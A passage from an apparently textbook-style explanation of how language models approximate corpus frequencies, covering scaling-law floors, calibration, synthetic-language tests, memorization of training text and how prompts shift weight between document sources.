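N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that remains however large N and D become. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the corpus grows. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink.

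The earlier split of cross-entropy into entropy and KL divergence explains the formula. On new text, the source distribution replaces the empirical one, so the average entropy is the floor E and the average KL divergence is the rest of the loss. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) proposed this reading, provided that a model with unlimited size and data would match the source. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes one part of the KL divergence to finite data and the other to a finite number of parameters.

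For the Delphi models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a simpler version with one shrinking term, because the larger models also trained on more text. They estimated a floor of 0.317 nats per byte and an exponent of 0.313. A Delphi model with 998 million parameters had a loss of 0.583, which is 0.266 above the floor. The largest has 9.7 times as many parameters, and 9.7 to the power −0.313 is 0.49, so its loss should be 0.266 × 0.49 = 0.130 above the floor. The measured gap is 0.129, though this isn't an independent test because the fit included both models. Halving the gap takes about nine times as many parameters, with the training text increased on the same schedule.

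At 4.9 bytes per token, 0.129 nats per byte is an average KL divergence of about 0.63 nats per token. The model that gave Canberra 0.9 and the other cities 0.05 each had a divergence of 0.364 from the invented corpus. So by this estimate, a base model with nearly ten billion parameters is, on average, further from the source distribution than that model was from its corpus. The divergence varies widely around this average, since some tokens are almost certain and leave a model little room for error.

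The floor is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has a model of unlimited size with which to measure it, so researchers extrapolate it from the curve. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider floors from 0.260 to 0.334 plausible, which puts the Delphi model's average divergence between 0.55 and 0.92 nats per token. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds uncertainty to a forecast, on top of the uncertainty that grows with distance from the measured models. In an extreme case from particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the same formula to models that classify collision data. The task has a floor above zero, but the fit was consistent with anything from zero to about 0.2. Leaving the floor out makes the exponents much too small and the fit worse, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

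The Chinchilla coefficients are still quoted but are now mainly of historical interest. The exponents were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, so halving the size term took about eight times as many parameters, and halving the data term about twelve times as many tokens. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to data reconstructed from the original study and estimated A, the coefficient of the size term, at 482, with a standard error of 125, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' 406. That difference alone could be chance, but a joint test of all the coefficients decisively rejected the original values. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds that the two-variable formula generally fits poorly and has no theoretical basis.

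Some of the gap above the floor could be due to chance, since training runs with different random starting values give slightly different models. Averaging their predictions cancels errors that differ between runs. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged three Delphi models of the largest size, the loss fell from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, which removed only about a twelfth of the estimated gap. The three models share the rest of the error, as one would expect if it comes from their common size and training text.

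### What still holds at the end of training

Training stops making progress at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero for every parameter. Each zero gives an equation that the model's errors satisfy, even if the model can't match the corpus frequencies in every context.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector of internal features by a set of weights to get the score of each token. If hᵢ(t) is feature i at position t, the score of token k there is

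zₖ(t) = Σ wₖᵢ hᵢ(t) + bₖ,

where the sum runs over features. The number bₖ is the output bias of token k, which is the same at every position. Many large models leave it out, but it gives the simplest equation.

As shown earlier, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the predicted probability qₖ(t) minus yₖ(t), which is 1 if token k came next and 0 if it did not. Changing the bias shifts the score equally at every position, so at a stationary point

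Σ [qₖ(t) − yₖ(t)] = 0,

with the sum over all positions in the corpus. The average probability that the model gives a token is therefore exactly the token's overall frequency. Suppose that "Sydney" occurs seven times in the 4,000 tokens of the invented corpus. Then its probability, averaged over all 4,000 positions, must be 7/4,000, or 0.00175. But the equation doesn't say where the probability goes. A model that ignored the context and gave Sydney 0.00175 everywhere would satisfy it.

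The weights supply more equations. Changing wₖᵢ shifts the score in proportion to the feature, so

Σ [qₖ(t) − yₖ(t)] hᵢ(t) = 0

for every token and every feature. The prediction errors add up to zero when we weight each by the value of the feature. Suppose that some feature is 1 after "The capital of Australia is" and 0 everywhere else. Then the errors after those words add up to zero, and the average predictions there are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose instead that the nearest thing the model has is a feature that is 1 before any city name. Then the equation fixes only the average over all those positions, and the model may give Canberra too much after one phrase and too little after another. In real networks, features overlap and take graded values, so the equations constrain weighted sums rather than tidy averages.

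A more general form of the same rule applies to parameters deeper in the network. For each parameter, the errors for all tokens at all positions add up to zero when weighted by how strongly the parameter affects each score.

These equations hold for the training text, at an exact stationary point, with cross-entropy as the only loss. Weight decay adds a term to the right-hand side, as it did for the scores in the last section, and developers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The equations are therefore best read as describing what training moves towards.

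#### The output layer

Matching the frequencies in every context would require one equation per token for each context. The last layer provides only one per token for each feature, plus one per token for the bias. Models have thousands of features, but their vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the number of contexts is far larger. Such a layer is low-rank, so it can produce only a small subset of all conceivable scores, however well the rest of the network works.

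Suppose a model has one feature and no bias, and training on other contexts has fixed the weights at 1 for Canberra, 0 for Sydney and −1 for Melbourne. The ratio of Canberra's probability to Sydney's will then equal the ratio of Sydney's to Melbourne's, whatever the feature's value. In the corpus, these ratios are 2 and 3, so no feature value reproduces the corpus frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. With thousands of features and freely chosen weights, a real model can match the corpus frequencies in any single context, but not in all contexts at once.

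### Merged contexts

Suppose a larger corpus contains "The capital of Australia is" equally often on reference pages and in forum posts. Canberra follows in 90 percent of cases on the reference pages and in 30 percent in the posts. A model without the capacity to distinguish the two contexts has to give Canberra the same probability q in both. This in effect pools the contexts, so the loss is lowest when q is the average of the two shares, 0.6, for the same reason as in the count formula.

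The model's probability is 0.6 in both contexts, but it should be 0.9 on the reference pages and 0.3 in the posts. The errors are −0.3 and +0.3, which sum to zero as the equation for the bias requires. If we treat every other city as a single alternative, the KL divergence is 0.226 nats for the reference pages and 0.184 for the posts. Merging therefore raises the loss by an average of 0.205 nats per statement.

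Merging contexts causes the largest errors for the rare ones. If the reference pages contained the statement ten times as often as the forum posts, the merged probability would be (10 × 0.9 + 0.3)/11 ≈ 0.85. This is close to the correct value of 0.9 for the reference pages, but almost three times the 0.3 share of forum posts that name Canberra.

A network rarely merges two contexts completely. Because its features are graded, it may assign a probability of 0.7 in one context and 0.5 in the other, moving each only part of the way towards the average.

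### Calibration

A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 in both contexts is right on average, because Canberra follows in 60 percent of those cases taken together. A model is calibrated if this holds for every probability it gives. Calibration is a weaker property than matching the frequencies, which requires the probabilities to be right in each context separately.

A model that matched the source distribution would be calibrated, but real models fall short of it. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked when minimising a proper loss, such as cross-entropy, still produces calibration in a model that cannot reach this ideal. For predictions of yes-or-no events, they show that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when post-processing cannot lower its average loss. Post-processing here means adjusting the model's probability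 using only that probability, for example by replacing every 0.7 with 0.5.

If a model assigns probability 0.7 to events that happen half the time, changing 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the cross-entropy on those events from 0.780 to 0.693. Any uncalibrated model can be improved in this way. If the events happen 70 percent of the time, 0.7 already gives the lowest possible average loss, because the loss is proper, and any change makes it worse. In the merged example, a post-processing function receives 0.6 from both contexts, so it must return the same value for both, and the best such value is 0.6.

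The requirement that no function can help is too strict for a network, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for functions that adjust the probability gradually. For the squared loss, the square of their measure of calibration error is at most the improvement that such functions can achieve. If these functions could reduce a model's loss by at most 0.0001, its calibration error would be at most 0.01.

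Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration for every type of model. Logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a number x by fitting an S-shaped curve, provides a counterexample. Suppose half the cases are "no", with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The chance of "yes" is then 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The S-shaped curve can't follow these steps, and the best-fitting one reaches 0.7 at a point in the middle region, where the true chance is still one half. This curve satisfies the stationarity equations, which require its errors to add up to zero both unweighted and weighted by x. It still isn't calibrated, because those equations only constrain sums over all the cases, while calibration has to hold separately for each predicted value.

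Błasiok and colleagues think that large networks are more likely to be well calibrated. A deep network can represent a simple post-processing function with a few extra layers, so if such a function would lower the loss, further training should find it. This explanation is heuristic, and they do not prove it for the training methods in use. It also assumes low loss on new data, not just on the training data. They suggest that earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated because they were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost exactly. For a language model that passes once over a huge corpus, training loss and loss on new text are nearly the same.

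The measurements fit this explanation. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted corrections to 45 base models, using only each model's predictions, and tested them on held-out parts of their August 2026 text. The corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34 percent in every case. The researchers also compared the probability of each model's top choice with how often that choice was right. The average difference was 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for the Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 for Alibaba's Qwen models. They warn that a small improvement sets only a lower limit on the calibration error, because a better correction might have found more.

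For the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model, the best correction saved about 0.0006 nats per byte, less than half a percent of the estimated 0.129-nat gap above the floor. Almost all of the detected gap therefore comes from failing to use the context fully, rather than from assigning the wrong probabilities given what the model has picked up. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that, in a calibrated model, the whole gap equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction. In the merged example, this is the 0.205 nats that a reader would gain by knowing whether the page was a reference entry or a forum post. In their extreme case, a model that ignores the context and always predicts the overall token frequencies is perfectly calibrated but has a very high loss.

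### Calibration within groups

A stronger property would rule out the merged example. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many groups, not just overall. For a yes-or-no outcome y (1 or 0) and a model that gives probability f(x) in context x, the condition is that

| average of c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x)) | ≤ γ

for every function c in some chosen family. Each c takes values between −1 and 1 and picks out a group, and γ is the tolerance. The stationarity equations have the same form, with the model's own features in place of c. In the merged example, let c be 1 on reference pages and −1 in forum posts. The average is then ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.3, so the model fails for any tolerance below 0.3.

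Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, prove that minimising the loss can make a model multicalibrated even when it is far from the ideal. Their groups are those that a small network of k nodes can pick out. For any α above zero, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size is multicalibrated with a tolerance of √α, for all but at most (k + 2)/α sizes.

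The proof starts from a network that fails the test, meaning that some small network can identify a group where its predictions are off. Using the small network to adjust those predictions gives a larger combined network whose loss is lower by more than α. But the lowest achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the allowed size grows, so it can drop by that much at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, the best network passes the test.

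The theorem guarantees little about a statement as rare as the one about Australia's capital. With k = 100, there can be 10,200 exceptional sizes at a tolerance of 0.1 and more than a million at 0.01. The condition also averages over all the text, so a group that makes up less than a hundredth of it can't break a tolerance of 0.01, even if every prediction in the group is completely wrong. The statements about the capital fall below that share even in the invented corpus. Błasiok and colleagues add that the result concerns what networks can represent and doesn't show that ordinary training finds the best network.

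### Which frequencies a model learns first

Capacity limits what a model can hold at the end of training, but during training the model learns some frequencies much sooner than others. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 copies of models saved at successive points in training. These included the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 18 smaller models that they trained themselves. Six of the 18 were transformers like Pythia, and the others used the Mamba or RWKV architecture. All 18 were trained on OpenWebText, and matching runs used the same text in the same order.

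The researchers took tens of thousands of words from sentences that did not occur in any of the training corpora. They compared the probability that the model gave each word with the word's relative frequency in the model's own training corpus, both overall and after the previous one, two, three and four words.

In every model, the correlation with overall word frequency peaked first, followed in order by the correlations with two-, three-, four- and five-word frequencies. As the correlation with each longer pattern rose, the correlations with shorter ones fell. They fell furthest in the largest models. The smaller models stayed closer to the simple frequencies, perhaps because they lacked capacity.

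Michaelov and colleagues then predicted each model's log-probabilities from the word's overall frequency, its five-word frequency, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it. When overall frequency had its greatest influence, these three quantities explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell, but it stayed at or above 50 percent even in the largest models. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, after about 42 million tokens, the log-probabilities of any two of the 18 models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across the three designs.

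These correlations show that models follow the same order, but not that they match the frequencies at any stage. Doubling every log-probability would leave a correlation unchanged, although it would turn a probability of 0.6 into 0.36. The comparisons also stop at five words, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

Even late in training, the models still gave common words more probability than their five-word frequencies justified. After "The capital of Australia is", this bias would favour whichever city people mention more often in general. In ordinary English text that is probably Sydney, so a model could give Sydney a higher probability than its frequency after that phrase in the corpus.

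Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation of why longer patterns need more data. They measured how strongly tokens depend on tokens n positions earlier, and they take this dependence to weaken in proportion to n^(−β). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P, and a model cannot learn a dependence weaker than the noise. Detecting a dependence half as strong therefore requires four times as much text. The distance beyond which earlier tokens are of no use to the model grows in proportion to P^(1/(2β)).

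Cagnetta and colleagues link the order of learning to the shrinking terms in the scaling law. The entropy of the next token falls toward a final value with more context, and they take the excess over that value to shrink as n^(−γ), where γ is now an exponent rather than a tolerance. They estimated γ at 0.325 for TinyStories and 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. If the model quickly learns everything within its usable distance, the loss above the floor shrinks as P^(−γ/(2β)). They trained small transformers on samples of different sizes from both collections, and the measured exponents closely matched the prediction. The assumption of quick learning may not hold for other kinds of model, and they expect it to fail for n-gram models because the number of contexts to count grows too fast. They tested only cases where the amount of data, not the size of the model, set the limit.

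On this account, the amount of training text also determines which contexts a model pools. As the model learns to distinguish more contexts, its probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" would move from the frequencies pooled across all documents towards those within each kind of document.

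## Tests against a known distribution

The last section's estimate that the largest Delphi model is about 0.63 nats per token from the source distribution depends on an extrapolated floor. A direct test would compare the probability a model gives a sentence with the sentence's true probability, which nobody knows for natural text.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) illustrates the problem with two strings: a sentence about a pond in a city park that was full of Diet Coke, and a jumble of real and invented words. Probably neither had occurred before, so both have a count of zero, yet any reader of English would call the first far more probable. Nobody can say whether it is a million or a trillion times more probable. The loss on held-out text doesn't show whether a model gets such probabilities right, because a model can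 have a good average loss while giving badly wrong probabilities to rare sentences.

Researchers have tried partial substitutes for a known distribution, as Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* Meister and Cotterell compared overall statistics of human and generated text, such as sentence lengths and the frequencies of common words, and found mismatches. Ilia and Aziz collected people's next-word predictions and found that they agreed poorly with those of language models. Neither study could give the correct probability of any particular text.

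### Building a target

Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing natural text with text from a source whose probabilities they can calculate. They draw a corpus from the source, train a new model on it, and compare the model's probabilities with the known ones. For the capital of Australia, they would set the shares at 60, 30 and 10 percent, draw many statements at random, and check how close the model comes to those shares rather than to the shares in the sample.

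The source has to be simple enough for its probabilities to be calculated, but complicated enough to be a fair test. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) uses a synthetic language of 1,024 tokens. A fixed formula with randomly chosen numbers turns the previous 16 tokens into a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A rough count of the likely next tokens, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, has a median of 177 and ranges from 7 to 398, compared with 1/0.46, or about 2.2, for the three cities.

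The formula's scores have a rank of at most 256, low enough for a small model's output layer to produce them exactly. If such a model still fails to match the target distribution, limited capacity is not the reason, whereas with natural text it could be.

### Numbers written in words

Ranga and colleagues made a language from the numbers 0 to 2,000,000 written out in English, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". It has 2,000,001 possible texts and a vocabulary of 37 tokens, including a few special symbols. Numbers have a natural order, so the researchers could assign them probabilities by simple rules. Writing them in words partly hides their values. "Three thousand one hundred and forty" looks much like "three hundred and one thousand and forty", although the second is nearly a hundred times the first.

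For each rule, they drew a sample a tenth the size of the language, about 200,000 numbers, and trained a new model of 6.3 million parameters with a design close to GPT-2. Under the uniform rule, every number is equally likely. Under the linear rule, a number's probability grows in proportion to its size, and the binomial rule concentrates the probability near one million. The last two rules follow a wave,

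p(x) = P₀ × (1 + sin(2πx/T)),

where T is the period and P₀ makes the probabilities add up to one. The table gives the KL divergence from the target, in nats per number, at the first and last saved copies of the model.

| Target | First copy | Last copy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.228 | 0.004 |
| Linear | 0.387 | 0.029 |
| Wave with period 10 | 0.427 | 0.007 |
| Wave with period 3 | 0.688 | 0.732 |
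| Binomial | 82.1 | 24.9 |

These divergences are estimates, equal to half the average squared difference between the model's log-probability and the target's. The approximation is good when the distributions are close. By this formula, a divergence of 0.004 means that the model's probability for a typical number was within about 9 percent of the correct value, compared with about 12 percent for the wave with period 10. The binomial values are large because almost all numbers have a target probability near zero, where small absolute errors produce very large ratios. Ranga and colleagues instead judge the binomial case from a graph, which shows the model following the target closely.

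In the uniform case, about 90% of the numbers never occurred in the training sample. The count formula would give each of them zero probability, and would give a number drawn once ten times its correct probability. The network spread its probability almost evenly over all the numbers, whether or not they were in the sample. This smoothing moved its probabilities away from the corpus frequencies and towards the source distribution.

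The model could do this because numbers close in size usually share their first words, and the last word reveals the last digit, which alone determines the wave with period 10. The wave with period 3 depends on the remainder after division by 3, which no single word reveals. Numbers with remainder 1 should be 14 times as common as numbers with remainder 2, but after training, the model gave all three remainder groups about the same probability.

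An exactly flat model has a true divergence of 0.298 from this wave, well below the 0.732 in the table. But if the test numbers are spread evenly over the whole range, the half-squared formula gives 0.738 for a flat model. The reported score therefore probably overstates the divergence but confirms that the model ended up flat.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. A hundred, a thousand and a million all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a program reading the words one by one needs to track only the remainder of the digit sum so far, which has three possible values. The training sample contained strong evidence of the pattern, and 6.3 million parameters should be enough to represent it. The model did not learn it and gave each group the average, as it would for contexts it lacks the capacity to tell apart.

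### Why "one" gets too much probability

In all these experiments, the models gave too much probability to the numbers from one to ten and the multiples of ten below a hundred, and the probability of "one" was highest of all. These numbers occur most often inside longer ones, and Ranga and colleagues call the effect a substring bias. It also appeared in a model that had trained once on every number in the language, so missing examples can't fully explain it.

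By the chain rule, the probability of the complete text "one" is the probability that a text begins with "one" times the probability that it then ends. Under the uniform target, 1,101,101 of the numbers begin with "one", mostly followed by "million" or "hundred", and only one of them ends there. The end symbol should therefore have a probability below one in a million after an opening "one". But 180,000 other numbers end with "one", as in "three hundred and one". A network that treats these contexts as even slightly alike will give the end symbol far too much probability after an opening "one".

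The loss barely penalizes a model for overproducing "one". If the model gave "one" 100 times its proper probability, the average loss would rise by only about 0.00005 nats per number, because the extra probability would come in tiny amounts from two million other numbers.

Ranga and colleagues expect the same bias in models of natural language, and suggest that a model whose corpus contains more "yes" than "no" answers will answer "yes" too readily. They did not test this, and their example concerns common answers rather than strings inside longer strings. Michaelov and colleagues found more direct evidence in English, where models gave common words more probability than their five-word frequencies justified.

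### A language sampled from a trained model

In 2022, LeBrun and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 design on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and used it as the source, to get a target closer to English. Some of its sentences are plausible ("so what's going to happen?") and others are odd, but the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each one. They divided the model's scores by 0.85 before applying softmax, which favours the likelier words a little more, to bring its uncertainty closer to that of natural text.

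They then drew a million sentences, trained new models on them, and tested those models on 500,000 further sentences from the same source. For each sentence x, they measured

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x),

where p_M is the new model's probability and p_L the true one. A negative error means that the model underestimates the sentence. The new models were transformers of several sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of network. All of them underestimated most of the test sentences.

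Part of this result was certain in advance, because the average of error(x) over sentences drawn from the source is minus the KL divergence from the source to the model. KL divergence is never negative, so any imperfect model underestimates on average. For the model that gives Canberra 0.9 and the other cities 0.05 each, the errors are +0.41 for Canberra, −1.79 for Sydney and −0.69 for Melbourne. Their average, weighted by the corpus shares, is −0.364, which is minus the divergence calculated earlier. It is negative even though the model overestimates the probability of Canberra, the answer in six out of ten sentences.

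The mathematics does not determine which sentences a model will underestimate most. In the experiment, the errors grew as the true probability fell, and faster than in proportion. Rare sentences tend to be long, so an accumulation of small errors at each token could have explained this. LeBrun and colleagues checked by multiplying the average error per token by the length of the sentence, but long sentences had larger errors than this predicts.

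Training longer on the same million sentences did not improve the model's probabilities for new sentences. After about five passes, its probabilities for training sentences, both common and rare, were close to the true ones, but it still underestimated the probabilities of other sentences. Even for the training sentences, its probabilities matched the source distribution rather than the corpus frequencies. One example sentence in the paper has a true probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. If it appeared once in a million training sentences, its corpus frequency would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

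Training on a new half-million sentences in each of 60 rounds reduced the errors, but they levelled off without reaching zero. The transformers made better use of the extra text than the LSTM did.

If a model gives too little probability to the sentences of its source, some other strings must receive too much. The common sentences did not, so LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. As the number of changes grew, the model went from underestimating the strings' probability to overestimating it. It also overestimated most random strings of tokens. Cross-entropy does little to prevent this, since a little probability on gibberish barely raises the loss. LeBrun and colleagues measured the error on each string. This shows which strings receive too much probability, but not how much of the total probability goes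 to gibberish.

The new models also became more accurate when LeBrun and colleagues raised the divisor from 0.70 to 1.15 in steps, which spread the source's probability over more sentences. They conclude that neural language models spread their probability too evenly.

### From small tests to large models

When the target distribution is known, researchers can tell which errors come from the training method and which from the text. Unlike in any experiment on web text, the researchers could change the number language's rule while keeping the model, the amount of data and the wording fixed, so they can attribute the difference between periods 10 and 3 to the rule.

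The size of the errors is harder to generalize. A divergence of 0.004 nats for a whole number is a poor guide to the errors on a corpus where the next word depends on facts, style and the author's purpose. The failures may not generalize either. A model with a thousand times as many parameters and much more data might learn the rule for remainders, and we can't tell from a 6.3-million-parameter model whether it would. LeBrun and colleagues note that their target was probably easier to learn than English, because transformers were learning text that another transformer had generated. That suggests models would do worse on real text, though the larger models and corpora now in use would tend to reduce the errors.

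The evidence from larger models is mixed. Merrill and colleagues found that samples from the largest Pythia model had more new word pairs than human text, as an overly even distribution would produce, but fewer new ten-token sequences. Synthetic languages also differ from the web in a basic way, because their texts all follow one distribution, whereas web pages come from authors who contradict each other, and the text often contains clues to who is writing.

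### Copied passages

For real text, the corpus itself can serve as the known distribution. A model that matched its corpus exactly would produce each document as often as the corpus contains it, which Kandpal and colleagues call perfect memorization. In 2022 they measured how far models were from this by sampling text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counting how often 100-character passages from the training text appeared. They scaled the counts to an output as large as the corpus, so that under perfect memorization a passage with ten copies in the corpus would appear ten times.

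Passages with ten copies in the corpus appeared in the models' output about 1,000 times as often as passages with one copy. They would have appeared only ten times as often if the models had matched the corpus frequencies. Passages at every level of repetition appeared less often than in the corpus, and those with a single copy hardly ever appeared. The pattern held for different passage lengths, model sizes and sampling methods. Doubling the number of passes over the corpus roughly tripled how often the models generated training passages, at every level of repetition.

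Smoothing should have an effect of this kind, because it takes proportionally more from rare items. Absolute discounting, which subtracts a fixed amount D from every count, is the simplest version to test. It gives the observed ratio if

(10 − D)/(1 − D) = 1,000,

so D = 990/999, or about 0.991. Passages with one copy would then appear 0.009 times in an output the size of the corpus, and passages with ten copies 9.009 times. That is 90 percent of their corpus rate, whereas Kandpal and colleagues found that repeated passages came out far less often than the corpus contains them. A single discount on whole passages can fit the ratio or the low level, but not both.

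A better candidate explanation is that errors compound over the tokens of a passage. Suppose the model starts a 25-token passage as often as the corpus does, then continues correctly with a probability of 0.85 at each token if the corpus has ten copies of the passage and 0.707 if it has one. The model completes the first kind of passage 1.7 percent of the time and the second 0.017 percent. Because it also starts the first kind ten times as often, it produces those passages 1,000 times as often, and both kinds stay far below their corpus rates. These probabilities are made up, but they show that a modest difference per token can produce a large difference in how often the model reproduces a passage.

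Each city name in the invented corpus is a single token, so its error is not multiplied by errors on other tokens. The thousandfold ratio therefore gives no reason to expect that Canberra, with six mentions, would be hundreds of times as probable as Melbourne, with one.

Removing duplicates from the training data greatly reduced copying. Kandpal and colleagues drew a million samples from each of two models, one trained on C4 and the other on C4 with repeated passages of 50 tokens or more removed. The first model reproduced 1.43 million distinct training passages of 400 characters, and the second reproduced 68,000.

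### Repetition in later tests

More recent measurements also show that models seldom reproduce rare text. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, looked for real email addresses in the output of seven models with 70 million to 6 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the Pile, which contains emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers counted how often each address occurs in the Pile, then checked which addresses appeared at least once in 315,000 generated texts.

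| Occurrences in the Pile | Addresses | Share the models produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 26.9% |

The share barely changes up to 13 occurrences and then climbs steeply. Phone numbers followed a similar curve, from 1.4 percent to 26.3 percent. The flat start can be consistent with the other study's thousandfold rise between one copy and ten, because Makhlouf and colleagues recorded only whether an address ever appeared, which compresses large differences in how often it appeared. A model can also produce a real address it has not memorized by combining a common first name and surname in the company's usual format. Such guesses would set a minimum for the rates of rare addresses.

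Such guesses complicate many claims about memorization. *Position* (2026) reviews experiments and concludes that a model needs substantial repetition to memorize text verbatim. When a model appears to have memorized text after seeing it once, it has often rebuilt the text from a template or a frequent pattern.

Comparing a model with one that did not train on the same text helps measure how much it has memorized. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model by having it complete Python functions from its training data. Olmo 3 came close to the original text in 1.6 percent of cases, and a reference model did so in 1.2 percent. Some of the reference model's matches may come from nearly identical code in its own corpus, and others from predictable standard code. By a stricter criterion, which counts only completions that can't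 be explained without exposure to the text, Olmo 3 had memorized about 0.5 percent of the functions. The 7-billion-parameter version, trained on the same data, memorized up to 50 percent fewer.

These comparisons still leave the effect of repetition uncertain, because the text that people copy differs from the text they don't. A licence notice or an email signature is short, formulaic and easy to predict, however many copies exist. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability. The researchers took excerpts from old books, discarded those that a model trained only on ordinary web text already seemed to know, and inserted the rest into a large web corpus between 1 and 128 times. They grouped the excerpts by number of insertions and made sure the groups were equally hard to predict beforehand,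 so any difference in how well a model reproduces them should come from the number of insertions.

The timing of repeated examples during training may matter too. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that nobody yet knows how it affects what a model retains. The earlier discussion of training in phases suggests that late copies would have more influence.

### The same fact in two directions

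The frequencies in a corpus shape a model's answers in more ways than through exact repetition. "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul" and "Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego" state the same fact, but the count formula treats them as separate contexts with separate counts. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise such a fact equally well in both directions.

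Researchers took pairs of spouses, siblings, twin towns and neighbouring places from a public database, and counted how often each name occurred in an 11-terabyte version of Dolma, the corpus that Ai2 published for its OLMo models. They then asked OLMo 2 models about each pair in both orders. In the pairs of most interest, one name occurred at least 100,000 times and the other at most 1,000. They counted a fact as recognised if the model answered "yes" to any of up to 36 versions of the question, which used different forms of the names.

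The 32-billion-parameter model recognised 70.9 percent of 1,005 marriages when the more frequent name came first and 45.0 percent when it came second. For siblings, the figures were 78.6 and 67.5 percent. The gap for marriages narrowed from 26 percentage points to 9 as the rarer name became more common, and was not significant when both names were frequent. Questions about neighbouring places showed almost no gap for the rarest names. Models from Meta and Alibaba, whose training text is not public, showed a similar pattern.

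He and colleagues suggest that writers tend to put well-known people first, as the subject of the sentence, so the corpus contains more text in one direction than in the other. If so, frequency matching predicts the asymmetry. A model trained on a corpus with many statements like "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and few that begin "Canberra is" would learn the first direction much better than the second.

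However, they counted only the names, not the statements, so the explanation remains a conjecture. All their questions also concerned true facts, so a model that answered "yes" more readily when a famous name came first would produce the same gap. Only questions about false pairs could rule that out. The models had also gone through post-training and were answering questions rather than continuing text, so the percentages are not estimates of any frequency in the corpus.

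## What a model does when its documents disagree

The probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three cities apply only when the prompt is just "The capital of Australia is". Most prompts contain more than that, and their vocabulary, tone and layout suggest what kind of document they might come from. A model lowers its loss by distinguishing reference entries from forum posts, as the section on capacity showed, so its answer depends on which kind of document the prompt resembles.

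### Splitting a prediction by source

Suppose that every document comes from one of several sources, such as encyclopedias and forums. One can then write the probability of a next token w as

P(w | prompt) = Σ P(s | prompt) × P(w | prompt, s),

where the sum runs over sources s. Here P(s | prompt) is the probability that a text with this beginning comes from source s, and P(w | prompt, s) is the share of such texts from that source that continue with w. The equation holds for any corpus that one can sort into sources. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each source:

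P(s | prompt) = P(s) P(prompt | s) / Σ P(r) P(prompt | r),

with the lower sum running over all sources r. A source has more weight if it is large, and if text like the prompt is common in it.

Take a larger corpus in which encyclopedias make up 40 percent of the text and forums 60 percent, and both use "The capital of Australia is" equally often per token. In encyclopedias "Canberra" follows 99 percent of the time, and in forums 55 percent. After the bare words, Canberra gets

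0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

If a few sentences come before those words, in a style ten times as likely in an encyclopedia as in a forum, the weights of 0.4 for encyclopedias and 0.6 for forums become 4 and 0.6. Encyclopedias then have 4/4.6 ≈ 0.87 of the total weight, and Canberra gets a probability of about 0.93. Each source contains the same statements as before, but the prompt has changed how much weight each source gets.

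| What precedes the statement | Weight of encyclopedias | Probability of Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Text ten times likelier in an encyclopedia | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Text ten times likelier in a forum | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| A sentence that gives Turkey's capital correctly | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| A sentence that gives Turkey's capital wrongly | 0.01 | 0.56 |

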